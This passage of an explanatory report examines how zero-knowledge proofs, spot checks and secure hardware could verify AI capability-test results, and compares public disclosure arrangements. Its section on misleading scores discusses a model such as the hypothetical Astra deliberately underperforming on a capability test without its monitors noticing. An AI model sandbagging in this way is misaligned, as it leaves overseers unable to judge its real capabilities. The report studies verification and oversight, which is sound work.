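*Sable* (2026) compares the systems by the time they need per token and per parameter in use. FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths of a second, and zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths on a model with 13 billion parameters. Part of the improvement comes from better hardware, because FlashProve ran on a newer chip.

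FlashProve still needs 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model alone. That is too much for every customer's question but might be acceptable for a safety test, which a developer runs only occasionally. If Heron produced a million tokens while attacking each of the 40 networks, one chip could prove all 40 million tokens in about four days at FlashProve's published speed. The proof would actually take longer, because that speed is for short exchanges, and a model that works for hours has to keep referring back to a long record.

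Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Anthropic calls FlashProve "intermediate progress". Its developers don't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the working code all match exactly. Song raises the more basic problem that FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while companies run their models with rounded decimals. The two versions can give different answers, especially over long texts.

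### Cheaper proofs by spot check

A developer can avoid most of the work of proving a whole calculation by proving only a random sample of its steps. It first commits to the whole calculation with hashes, so it can't alter any steps after learning which ones the checker will inspect. If 10 percent of the steps are false and the checker inspects 20 at random, the chance of catching at least one false step is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. If only 1 percent are false, the chance is 18 percent.

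*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method of this kind that takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a calculation, but each check reveals a few of the model's weights. The method in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead generates proofs for randomly chosen layers of a model. It scaled to a model with 70 billion parameters, though in only one run.

Song combines spot checks with zero-knowledge proofs in a system designed to work on the model exactly as a company runs it. A full proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds. At the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the calculation and still pass. Song argues that the usual ways of cheating, such as swapping in a smaller model, would change far more than that. Reducing the share a company could skip to 10 percent would require 2,073 samples instead of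 315 and about 6.6 times as much computation per proof.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) also propose a way to verify training in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They note that many rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and that governments have to rely on companies to report that amount. They argue that zero-knowledge proofs could replace this self-reporting, although other recent analyses considered such proofs impractical for the largest models. If Peigné, Nguyen and Wang are right, officials could check some of the figures that Belfield wants companies to disclose.

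### Why a proven score can still mislead

Suppose Larkfield publishes a proof that Heron broke into only 12 of the 40 networks. The proof would be valid even if Larkfield had chosen networks that were unusually hard to attack, tested the version of Heron that refuses to help with hacking, or given it poor instructions and no tools. It would also be valid if Larkfield had run the test ten times and proved only the lowest score. South and colleagues accept that a verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

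A proof also covers only what happens inside the model. Song's system doesn't check information from outside tools, such as a mock network. So a proof could confirm every command Heron issued without showing whether the network was actually compromised, or whether a setup error had made it too easy to compromise.

The model may also deliberately do badly on a capability test. Astra could do this without its monitors noticing, and a proof would still certify the low score. Song explicitly excludes cases where a model chooses to cut its reasoning short. Testers can try to bring out a hidden ability by training the model further on the task, but the trained model then has a different hash from the one in use. Schnabl and colleagues' system can certify that one model is a compressed version of another, and they think it could be extended to cover further training.

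A proof also cannot show that something did *not* happen. Larkfield could prove that Heron produced a particular answer, but not that only thirty employees had access or that no second copy was running elsewhere.

Cryptography is therefore most useful alongside people who can judge the test. An outside expert could approve the plan and supply questions that Larkfield hadn't seen. Larkfield would publish the plan's hash and run the test a fixed number of times in secure hardware. It would then have to publish the status by a set date, whatever the result. Larkfield still couldn't easily fake the score, and the expert could publicly object if the committee recorded "not met" after Heron had passed the agreed level. Each step exists in some form, but nobody appears to have combined them for a capability threshold.

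### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What the public learns | Who can detect a false report | What stays secret | Main way it fails | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status only, on fixed dates | The status for each threshold | Staff, and officials who have the evidence | Scores, methods and model names | A false "not met" looks like a true one | Not on a timetable, but OpenAI first announced Astra's status without scores |
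| Tiered sharing | A summary at most | Officials, experts or rivals who get the details | Whatever goes only to them | They notice a breach and stay silent | Partly, under EU and Californian law |
| Coordinated disclosure | Little until defenders have had time to act | The coordinator, if it can repeat the test | The ability and how to use it | The developer never reports | Partly, by Anthropic for Mythos Preview |
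| Delayed publication | The status and most of the evidence, months later | Outside experts, after the delay | Only the most dangerous details, in the end | The news comes too late to matter | Routinely for software flaws, but not for thresholds |
| Pooled totals | How many companies have crossed | The agency, and staff who know the total is too low | Company names | There are too few companies to hide among, and nobody to blame | US bank regulators |
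| Hash commitment | That a sealed document exists, and later what it says | Anyone can detect a later change, but not an original lie | The document, until someone opens it | The developer seals several versions or never opens one | Anthropic, for software flaws |
| Secure hardware | A score tied to one model and one test | Anyone who trusts the hardware maker | The weights and the questions | The test is weak, or someone breaks the hardware | A prototype, with an 8-billion-parameter model |
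| Zero-knowledge proof | A score tied to one model and one test | Anyone who checks the proof | The weights, and the answers if the developer wishes | The test is weak, or the model hides its ability | Prototypes, with models of up to 400 billion parameters |
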